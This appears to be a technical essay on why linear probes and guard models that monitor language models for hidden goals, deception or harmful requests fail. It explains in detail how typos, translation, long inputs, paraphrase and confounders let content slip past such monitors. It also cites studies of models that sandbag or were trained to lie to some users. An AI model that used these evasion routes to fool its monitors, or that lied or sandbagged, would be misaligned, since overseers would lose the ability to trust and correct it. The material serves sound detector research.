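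### The directions a probe does not read

A linear probe makes the problem easy to measure, because its score depends only on where the activations lie along its weight vector w. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer ignores the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w.

A goal can be hard to detect even if it isn't exactly at right angles to w. If a change in the goal moves the activations in a direction unrelated to w, the movement's component along w is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length, which is less than 2%. The probe registers only that component, and ordinary variation between prompts can easily hide it.

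Most of the 4,095 directions probably have nothing to do with the model's goal, so their number alone is little evidence that the detector ignores too much. But a detector can miss a relevant change even if it ignores only a few directions. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a classifier had to distinguish points on a small sphere from points on a larger one in 500 dimensions. It used only 490 of the coordinates and was almost perfect on ordinary test points. However, changing the other ten could move any point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the classifier's answer.

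A probe can also give a relevant feature too little weight. Suppose the bank's assistant has two informative activations. One measures how pushy its tone is, and the other is 1 if it aims to sell the bank's loan and 0 if it doesn't. In the training data, every assistant with the sales aim is also pushy, with activations (3, 1), while the honest ones have (0, 0). The line that separates the two groups by the widest margin has weights (3, 1) and constant −5.

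| Assistant | Activations | Sum | Score after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy, sales aim | (3, 1) | 9 + 1 − 5 = 5 | 0.99 |
| Honest | (0, 0) | −5 | 0.01 |
| Polite, sales aim | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.02 |

The probe classifies all its training data correctly but fails to flag the polite assistant with the sales aim. The activation for the aim is clearly readable, with a value of 1, but the larger difference in tone determines most of the score.

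If the weight on the aim were zero, the two polite assistants would have identical scores. In general, a detector cannot detect a goal that shows only in a feature it ignores. It can miss such goals and still have high accuracy if the ignored feature never varies on its own in the test set.

A more complex probe can read more than one direction, but it won't necessarily do so. The image classifiers that Jacobsen and Shah studied were deep nonlinear networks with ample capacity to use the features they ignored.

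### When one word changes the goal

The mismatch between distance and meaning is especially clear in text. Each pair below contains two instructions that the bank's assistant might follow. They differ by a few words at most, but the assistant would pursue a different goal under each.

| Change | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Do mention cheaper loans from other banks. | Do not mention cheaper loans from other banks. |
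| Beneficiary | Find the loan that earns the customer the most. | Find the loan that earns the bank the most. |
| Exception | Always explain the fees. | Always explain the fees, unless the customer might leave. |

"Pick whichever credit offer leaves the borrower best off" shares few words with the first instruction about earnings, but its goal is much the same. Replacing "customer" with "bank" alters far fewer words, yet it changes who benefits. A detector trained to give the same verdict after any change of up to eight words would have to treat the customer and the bank as the same beneficiary. The exception is even harder to detect, because the two assistants behave alike with every customer who seems likely to stay.

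Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found this trade-off in language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one model, BERT, to keep its answer when they replaced some words with synonyms. This reduced the share of its correct answers that synonym changes could overturn from 37% to 11%. But BERT also became more likely to wrongly keep its answer when a word was replaced with one of opposite meaning. That failure rate rose from 57% to 63%, and in another model the same training raised it from 56% to 67%.

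Some of the missed changes resemble a change in who benefits. BERT correctly inferred from a sentence about employers who were still driving that employers had continued to operate vehicles. When "employee" replaced "employers" in the conclusion, BERT still judged that it followed, with 99.5% confidence. A version of BERT trained to spot duplicate questions treated a question about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems as a duplicate of one about their difference.

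Chen and colleagues reduced both errors by training on both kinds of change at once. Their method pulls the internal representations of synonym pairs closer together and pushes those of antonym pairs apart. Failures fell to 34% on antonyms and 26% on synonyms. The synonym rate is lower than with ordinary training but well above the 11% from training on synonyms alone, so some of the trade-off remained. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a similar benefit for images if training uses both kinds of example at the same time rather than one after the other.

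These classifiers read text, whereas a goal detector has the advantage of reading the activations of a much more capable model. Such models do register small words. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding the negation moved the models' preferences towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of cases, but they still preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. Part of the network processed the "not" correctly, but later attention steps promoted the usual association anyway. Switching off some of those later steps raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. A detector that reads the middle of the network may therefore pick up a distinction that the output obscures.

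### Does a good representation solve the problem?

Results like this support an objection to the argument so far. A capable model must represent whatever affects its behaviour. If it represents honesty or a goal as one general concept, everything relevant may lie along a single direction, and a probe that finds this direction can ignore the other 4,095 without losing anything. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It found that linear probes for the truth of statements generalised better to new kinds of statement in larger models, which suggests that larger models represent truth more generally.

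A probe can misread a good representation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with statements about which country a city is in. In six base models (models not yet trained as assistants), a probe trained on negated statements perfectly separated the true ones from the false ones. In two of the models, Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements and applied it to the negated ones. This probe usually ranked false statements above true ones, with results equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.18 and 0.16. Its direction apparently tracked whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not", so it would treat "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as the same.

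Probes trained on simple statements did better on negated ones after both models had trained on example dialogues, scoring about 0.69 and 0.98. This improvement fits the proposal in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The objection is therefore sometimes right. But 0.69 is still poor, even though a probe trained on negated statements remained perfect in the same model.

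The most direct test concerns deception, which is only a stand-in for a hidden goal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with examples of deception in role-play and tested it on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUROC was 0.606, not much better than guessing. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869, even though it could use only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained information about sandbagging, most of which the first probe's direction did not capture.

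Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to about 14 of those 100 directions. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone, but its AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. The original training data could therefore produce a better probe, but the researchers found it by using labelled examples of sandbagging to choose the 14 directions. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily brought no real improvement.

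The study also used a language model to describe each direction and judge which ones looked general, without any examples from the new setting. This raised the AUROC only to 0.662 on sandbagging, but from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports in which a model hides insider trading. The study covers one model and one training set, so these numbers may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that the objection can fail even when the representation is good enough.

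A model may represent deception along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise arguments that a model had written for wrong answers. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until nothing useful remained. They found about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. The failure on sandbagging suggests that these directions don't always vary together, so a detector that reads only one could miss some deception. However, Boxo and colleagues studied different models and only deception on request.

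Designers can correct a blind spot once they know about it. *The Geometry of Truth* found that training on statements and their opposites made probes generalise better, because a feature that ignores the "not" no longer predicts the labels. But this training doesn't make a probe respond to a changed beneficiary or an added exception, so the designer needs training pairs for those distinctions too.

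## Should the verdict stay the same when only the wording changes?

The bank's customers misspell words, write in French or Swahili, and paste in forty pages of account statements before asking which loan to take. None of this changes the assistant's aim, so it should not change a goal detector's verdict. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing errors or bad grammar.

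A detector that fails on such messages gives less protection to some people, such as those who type badly or speak a language with little text online. It is also easy to evade, because anyone can change how they write.

Researchers have tested this mostly on detectors of malicious requests, false statements and unsafe replies. Like goals, these targets depend little on wording, so the results are a fair guide to how probes behave, but a weaker guide to how a model stores a goal.

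### How a typo reaches the probe

The activations at one token can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, David and colleagues replaced one letter of a word with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the arrows at that word before and after. The length hardly changed, but the arrow turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and the layer. For comparison, the arrows at the ends of two different prompts are about 35° apart in Llama's last layer.

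Such a turn can easily change a verdict. The bank's small probe, with weights (1.5, −1) and constant −1, scores activations of (2, 1) at 0.73. A 50° turn towards the second activation changes these to about (0.52, 2.17) and lowers the score to 0.08, below the threshold of 0.5. A 4° turn changes them to about (1.93, 1.14) and lowers the score only to 0.68, so the verdict stays the same. In a real model with thousands of activations, most of a turn is usually in directions that don't affect the probe's score, so the typical effect is smaller.

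The disturbance is also local, with less than 15% of it remaining about ten tokens after the typo. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message turned the final arrow by only 3° to 5°, whereas changing the last punctuation mark turned it by 8° to 26°. A typo's effect therefore depends largely on how close it is to the token that the probe reads, which for many probes is the last token of the user's message. When David and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", it treated the word as a misspelling of France and answered Paris, but the arrow at the end of the message had turned by 44°.

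To measure the effect on a detector, they trained a linear probe to recognise malicious messages, using 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. They then added ordinary slips to the test messages, such as a typo in the last word or a missing full stop, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which means the probe would miss 146 of every 1,000 malicious messages instead of 26. AUROC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925.

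Most of the new errors were misses, because the slips lowered the scores of malicious messages more than they raised those of harmless ones. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance, since the slips had also changed the order of the scores. The test is harsh, though, because most of the slips were near the end of the message, where they do the most harm. David and colleagues don't claim that real users make this particular combination of slips.

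The comparison also assumes that the errors did not change the user's intent. A language model judged 594 pairs of replies to the clean and altered versions of a message, and rated 94.6% of the pairs as reflecting the same understanding of the request.

### Reading from a better place

A more complex classifier, a small neural network reading the same final token, lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe. Reading more tokens helped a great deal, but when the typos were spread out, it also mattered how the probe combined those tokens. David and colleagues tested this by putting a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in recall at 1% false alarms, in percentage points.

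| What the probe reads | Slips near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Plain average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Average over all tokens with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest scores among all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A plain average gives every token the same weight, so it still works when there are a few bad tokens at the end, but not when they are spread throughout the text. Learned weights and maximum scores let a probe rely on the tokens that are still informative.

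Designers who want to keep a single-token probe have two other options. One is to train it on messages with random slips. This raised recall on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss, without hurting performance on clean messages.

The other option is to read a few tokens later. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and retrained the probe to read the end of that text, where most of the disturbance has faded. The system then discards the added text, so it cannot influence the model's reply. Recall was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on altered ones. The extra reading took less than four milliseconds for a single request, and the designer did not have to guess which mistakes users would make.

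This remedy worked less well on unfamiliar material. When David and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested the probe on it, recall on clean messages averaged 38.9% across the seven datasets where they could measure it. Reading later raised this to 47.2%, but typos then lowered recall by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary probe. New kinds of message therefore lowered recall far more than typos did, probably because the probe had learned false cues from its training data.

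### Is the information still there?

When a probe fails on altered text, the model may still represent the property clearly but in a way the probe doesn't detect, or the alteration may have made the representation itself less clear. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by training a new probe on the altered text.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this for the truth of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. For each alteration, they trained a probe on altered statements and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. A low score therefore can't be explained by the probe having been trained only on unaltered text.

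The retrained probes still got worse as the text became more unusual. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, their AUROC fell from 0.96 or higher. Haller and colleagues measured how unusual a text was by its *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities. (If the model gives each token in the text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.) The decline appeared across four model families and was just as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

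A larger model didn't solve the problem, and for one type of probe the decline was steepest in the largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B. Translation also lowered the AUROC a lot, although it hardly raised the perplexity. Negation did no harm once the probe had trained on negated statements, which fits Laubrock's finding that a probe can give wrong results even when the representation is good.

A third cause is possible too. The probe may still rank the cases correctly while all its scores have moved, so that the old threshold no longer fits. The three causes need different repairs:

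| Result on altered text | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The old probe ranks cases well, but its threshold no longer fits | Threshold | Reset it using a few examples |
| The old probe ranks cases badly, but a retrained one ranks them well | Probe | Train on more varied text |
| Even a retrained probe ranks cases badly | The activations it reads | Read other tokens or layers, tidy the text first, or improve the model |

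Retraining the probe recovered most of the loss in the experiment on malicious messages, which suggests the loss came largely from the probe, but retraining wasn't enough in the experiment on truth. The different targets may explain this. Malicious intent usually shows in many of a request's words, whereas the truth of "Paris is in France" depends on two names, and a typo in either can make it hard for the model to identify what the statement is about.

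Haller and colleagues also read activations only at the final token of each statement, where nearby typos do the most damage, so reading other tokens might have recovered some of the loss. But they found a similar decline when they asked the model directly whether each statement was true, which suggests that the model itself had become worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

This affects how far the result applies to goals. A truth probe that fails on garbled text may be accurately reflecting the model's confusion. But if the bank's assistant keeps selling the bank's loan to customers who can't spell, something inside it must still carry that aim, and a well-placed probe might find it.

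Zolfaghari's (2026) study of paraphrases, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, is harder to interpret. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly, but when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing. Swapping a few words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the question into another language and back.

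Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction is tied to the wording of the training questions. Yet for four of the five models, a probe trained on the original questions scored above 0.99 on a different set of exam questions, which surely differ more in wording from the originals than paraphrases do. Zolfaghari doesn't explain this contrast and didn't retrain a probe on the paraphrases. The results therefore show a severe failure, but not which of the three faults caused it.

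### Does the verdict survive translation?

Two studies looked for harmful intent in users' requests in other languages and reached opposite conclusions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) starts from the observation that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text. Across three models, the refusal rate fell from 87.9% in ten widely used languages to 43.9% in six others, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

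A direction for harmfulness taken from ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests when applied to 23 languages in all, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful requests scored lower in the languages with little text.

Suppose harmful requests in English score 3, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is 1. If every score is 2.5 lower in Swahili, harmful requests score 0.5 and harmless ones −3.5. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, but the detector misses all of them. A threshold of −1 for Swahili would fix this. In the real data, one or two examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

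Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this kind of test is too easy because its harmless requests look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a probe on English requests and tested it in nine other languages. With clearly harmless requests, its AUROC was between 0.977 and 1.000. When they repeated the experiment with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, the AUROC was still 0.993 in French but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic.

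Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the differences between languages. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese requests matched about equally well, but harder examples lowered the AUROC by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that the model splits some languages into many more tokens. Telugu needed about eight tokens for each English word and Mandarin about one. This explained part of the pattern, but nine languages are too few for a firm conclusion.

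Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness gets worse in these languages, but their experiment does not establish this, because the probe's training data included no examples in the test language. The model might represent the same distinction in Amharic along a different direction, and only a probe trained on Amharic could rule that out. Either way, an AUROC of 0.56 means the ranking is nearly random, and changing the threshold cannot fix it. Someone who had tested the detector only on easy examples would not have noticed the problem.

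### What happens in very long inputs?

Length affects many probes directly, because they combine the scores of all the tokens. Kramár and colleagues measured this with their probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. They surrounded requests with large amounts of code, and the harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes had trained only on shorter material, except in the last row of the table.

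| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores, using a probe trained with learned weights | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

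Averaging the token scores explains both extremes. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each. On its own, the request averages 5. In a 900,000-token prompt where every other token scores −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but the risk still grows with length. Averaging scores over short windows is a compromise, because a single stray token is no longer enough to trigger the detector.

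Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A better way of combining tokens worked nearly as well without the extra resources. Detectors that read text can also fail on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that Kramár and colleagues used to classify the prompts, missed 55% of the long attacks.

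### Training a detector to ignore phrasing

Designers can also train a detector explicitly for consistency across phrasings. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for *guard models*, which read a language model's replies and rate how safe they are. The method requires only a score for each phrasing, so it could in principle also be applied to a probe, which reads another model's activations rather than text.

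Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model rephrase each reply in several ways and then discard the versions it judged to have a different meaning. The remaining versions form a *paraphrase set*. They tested six guard models by measuring the *label flip rate*, the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict between safe and unsafe.

The flip rate was below 1% for replies that a guard model had confidently rated safe, but between 36% and 75% for replies it had confidently rated unsafe. The unsafe group was probably small, since its rates include exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, but it is worrying that rewording often changed a confident unsafe rating to safe.

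The label flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases, because a single flip is enough for the whole set to count as flipped. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing a flip. The rates for separate confidence groups also depend on how a detector spreads its scores. Pinneri and Louizos found that rescaling one model's scores cut the flip rate among its uncertain replies from 50% to 3%, although this rescaling cannot change any verdict and only moved replies from one group to another.

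To reduce the flips, they trained the guard models to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. If pᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase i, n is the number of paraphrases and t is a common target, the training minimises

(|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The result depends heavily on how the designer chooses the target t. Suppose five versions of a harmful reply have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their average is 0.52, so training towards the average teaches the model to classify all five as safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that, in practice, averaging often produced the lowest flip rates, but it also pushed scores towards "safe" and reduced accuracy on a separate test with human labels. They describe such a model as robust only "in a trivial sense".

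Their own rule checks whether a few scores lie far from the rest. If a few versions look much safer than the others, as here, the target moves down to the score a quarter of the way up the list, which is 0.25. If a few look much less safe, the target moves up. With this rule, the average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by one to three points in five of the six models and hardly changed in the sixth.

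Training on paraphrases also helped the models with other kinds of rewording, but not reliably. Pinneri and Louizos tested replies rewritten in unfamiliar styles, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips became rarer in all six models for replies first rated clearly unsafe, but more common in three of the six for replies first rated clearly safe.

The method uses no human labels, which saves money but limits the errors it can correct. If a guard model misjudges most versions of a reply, the training target will usually match that wrong majority verdict, and training will make the model wrong about the remaining versions too. A goal detector trained this way would also need pairs of texts with different goals.

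### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

All these tests and training methods assume that the altered text means the same as the original. That assumption is usually safe for typos but often not for paraphrases. Haller and colleagues left paraphrases out of their experiments partly because reliable ones are difficult to generate automatically.

*Guarding the Meaning* includes some doubtful paraphrase pairs. One rewrites "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. Another treats "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as equivalent, although only the second calls the conversation unsafe. One guard model scored these two differently, which may be justified.

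Pinneri and Louizos checked their automatic judge against 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted as equivalent, 64% were also equivalent by the human ratings. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. Most pairs in that benchmark differ in meaning, whereas most machine-written paraphrases probably don't, so the share of bad pairs in the training data may have been well below 36%. But slightly wrong paraphrases are harder to spot than unrelated sentences, which could push that share up.

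Human judgment isn't always a firm standard either. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that human annotators often disagree about whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. A common fault in its rewrites was turning "30%" into "roughly 30%", which makes a claim harder to refute. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) similarly warns that neither automatic scores nor its own manual checks can guarantee that a translated request is as harmful or harmless as the original.

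Changes in commitment are especially easy to miss. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), language models rewrote chest X-ray reports several times. The reports gradually became more certain, while scores for similarity of meaning stayed high. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives the example of dropping "some studies suggest" from a sentence. The central claim stays the same, but the writer now states it as fact.

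An edit this small can also change a goal. If a rewriting tool added an exception to the assistant's instructions and the designer trained the detector to treat the two versions as having the same goal, the detector would learn to ignore the exception.

One safeguard is to test the judge before trusting its pairs. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) plants a known change of commitment in a passage and tests whether a checker approves the change more readily when the surrounding text has also been rewritten. A designer could plant changes of goal in the same way and discard a judge that approves them. Even with better paraphrases, though, a detector built to ignore wording will miss any information about the goal that word choice carries.

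## Which cues get mistaken for the goal?

In the example of the pushy loan assistants, the probe learned mainly from tone. Tone was a *confounder*, a feature that accompanies the target in the training data without being the target. The probe misses the polite assistant with the sales aim, and it would also flag a pushy assistant that honestly looks for the best loan. That pushy assistant's activations of (3, 0) give a sum of 9 − 5 = 4 and a score of 0.98. One confounder can therefore make a probe both too invariant and too sensitive.

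To expose a confounder, a tester has to build cases where only the confounder or only the target is present. Researchers have done this mostly for probes that detect lies or harmful requests, but a goal detector trained on similar data could also track a confounder instead of the goal.

### Personas that deny the facts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested which cues lie detectors follow by having three language models play people who reject established facts. They wrote 15 personas: five present-day (such as astrologers), five fictional (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five historical (such as a medieval physician). A short system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, set up each persona, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther," without specifying what the model should answer.

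Each model answered the same 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses across all models. The first author checked by hand that the assistant's answers were true and that the persona's answers contradicted them.

The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer fits a persona the model is playing. This is because a user who reads that the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood is equally misinformed whether or not the model was playing a part. Whether a persona's beliefs and goals belong to the model is a separate question.

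Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they adapted to chat. All were linear and differed mainly in their training data. Most seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

Every false answer followed a persona prompt, and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only role-play would have scored 1. The researchers therefore added a control that placed both answers after the *same* persona prompt, as if the model had written them there. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt now came before both the true and the false answer about the Moon landing, so the prompt no longer indicated which answer was false.

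One probe, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another, which uses the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. At 0.328, a probe scores a true answer as more suspicious than a false one more often than not.

Another possible explanation is that the probes fail on text the model would not have written, since a model playing a conspiracy theorist would not normally give the true answer. To check this, the researchers also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, so unnatural text alone does not explain its failure.

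### Setting truth against its usual companions

A true answer usually also has a high probability under the model, agrees with the beliefs of the character the model is playing, and complies with the model's instructions. When the prompt has the model play a flat-earther, the false answer has all three properties. To separate these properties, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests, in each of which truth conflicts with one of them.

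The *likelihood* test is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds in which nearly all the answers were wrong, the model predicts another wrong answer and gives the true one a much lower probability.

In the *persona belief* test, the model plays characters such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so the true answer, 42, contradicts her belief without breaking any instruction.

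The *compliance* test uses sums such as 7 + 6, and the answer must be in square brackets. The correct answer is shown in round brackets, as (13), and the wrong answer in square brackets, as [11].

A probe that follows truth scores 1 on each test, and a probe that follows only the competing property scores 0. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and a new one the team designed.

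| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
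| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second-to-last row shows results for the kind of probe that worked so well on Anthropic's sleeper agents. It did little better than guessing on the personas, which supports the suspicion that the sleeper agents were easy to detect.

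Compliance misled the earlier probes most. All but one scored below 0.5 on that test, and the exception, which is not in the table, ranked answers backwards in other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to be honest, so a lie also breaks a rule, and the activations for lying and for breaking a rule may be similar. A goal detector with the same confounder might flag the bank's assistant for ignoring a formatting rule but not for following an instruction to mislead customers.

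A probe that fails a confounder test can still do well elsewhere. The probe in the fourth row has the lowest compliance score in the table, yet it lost almost nothing under the shared persona prompt. In its training data, the true and false replies to a question always followed the same system prompt, which may be why changing the system prompt had little effect on it.

### Training on cases where obedience means lying

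Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and on their negations. They then added questions with an instruction that can only be obeyed by giving a false answer. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer, "Yes", disobeys the instruction. The training data contained both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false.

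A probe that followed compliance would get the ordinary statements right and every one of these new cases wrong. So would a probe that followed likelihood, because the model put more than 99% of its probability on the obedient answer when choosing between the two answers. Of the three properties, only truth fits all the labels, so training no longer rewards the probe for following compliance or likelihood.

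The probe's reading position mattered more for the personas, while the training cases mattered more for compliance. Under the shared persona prompt, a probe that read the last word of a bare statement scored 0.607. Reading the token that marks the end of the reply raised this to 0.898, putting the statements into a chat lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding the forced answers to the training cases raised it to 0.976. On the compliance test, the forced answers accounted for nearly all the improvement, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

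The perfect scores on the three tests are weak evidence that the probe is reliable, because the team chose the training data to remove the confounders those tests check for. The persona result is stronger evidence, since the training data contained no personas. But the probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one.

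Passing a list of confounder tests doesn't show that the list is complete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, and separated the original persona answers perfectly, but it scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Some other, still unidentified confounder must have misled it. The new probe scored 0.988 under the same prompt, but it too could have a confounder that nobody has tested. Anyone who writes such tests into a detector's specification should therefore expect to add more.

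### When two labels always agree

The forced answers worked because they separated two labels that had agreed throughout the earlier training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the other value.

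If a truth probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are the same in every example. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Training an "answer probe" on these conversations would produce the same probe. If the model plays the game perfectly, the answer the game calls for is also the model's output, so the probe may be detecting what the model is about to say.

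Suppose a probe for the true value reads two activations. The first is 1 if the true value is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The second is 3 or −3 in the same way, depending on the answer the game calls for. The probe is trained on examples with allies, where the activations are always (1, 3) or (−1, −3). The line that separates these with the widest margin has weights (1, 3) and gives sums of 10 and −10. With rivals, the activations are (1, −3) or (−1, 3) and the sums are −8 and 8, so the probe gives the wrong value every time. Weights of (1, 0) would work with both allies and rivals, but they separate the allies' examples less widely, so training doesn't produce them.

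Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, although the first score alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

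The 0.006 also means the first probe predicted the called-for answer with an AUROC of 0.994. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so any pair of cases ranked correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other, and the two AUROCs add up to 1.

Ordinary validation cannot detect perfect aliasing. In another experiment, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, trained under differently worded system prompts, made no errors on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Two models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the true value, and the probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for these models.

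The same ambiguity could affect the bank. It might train a probe on honest sessions to detect which loan the assistant rates best for the customer. In those sessions, the assistant always recommends the loan it rates best, so the probe might learn to detect the recommendation instead. When an assistant with a sales aim recommends the bank's loan, the probe would then pick that loan as the one the assistant rates best, even if it rates another loan higher.

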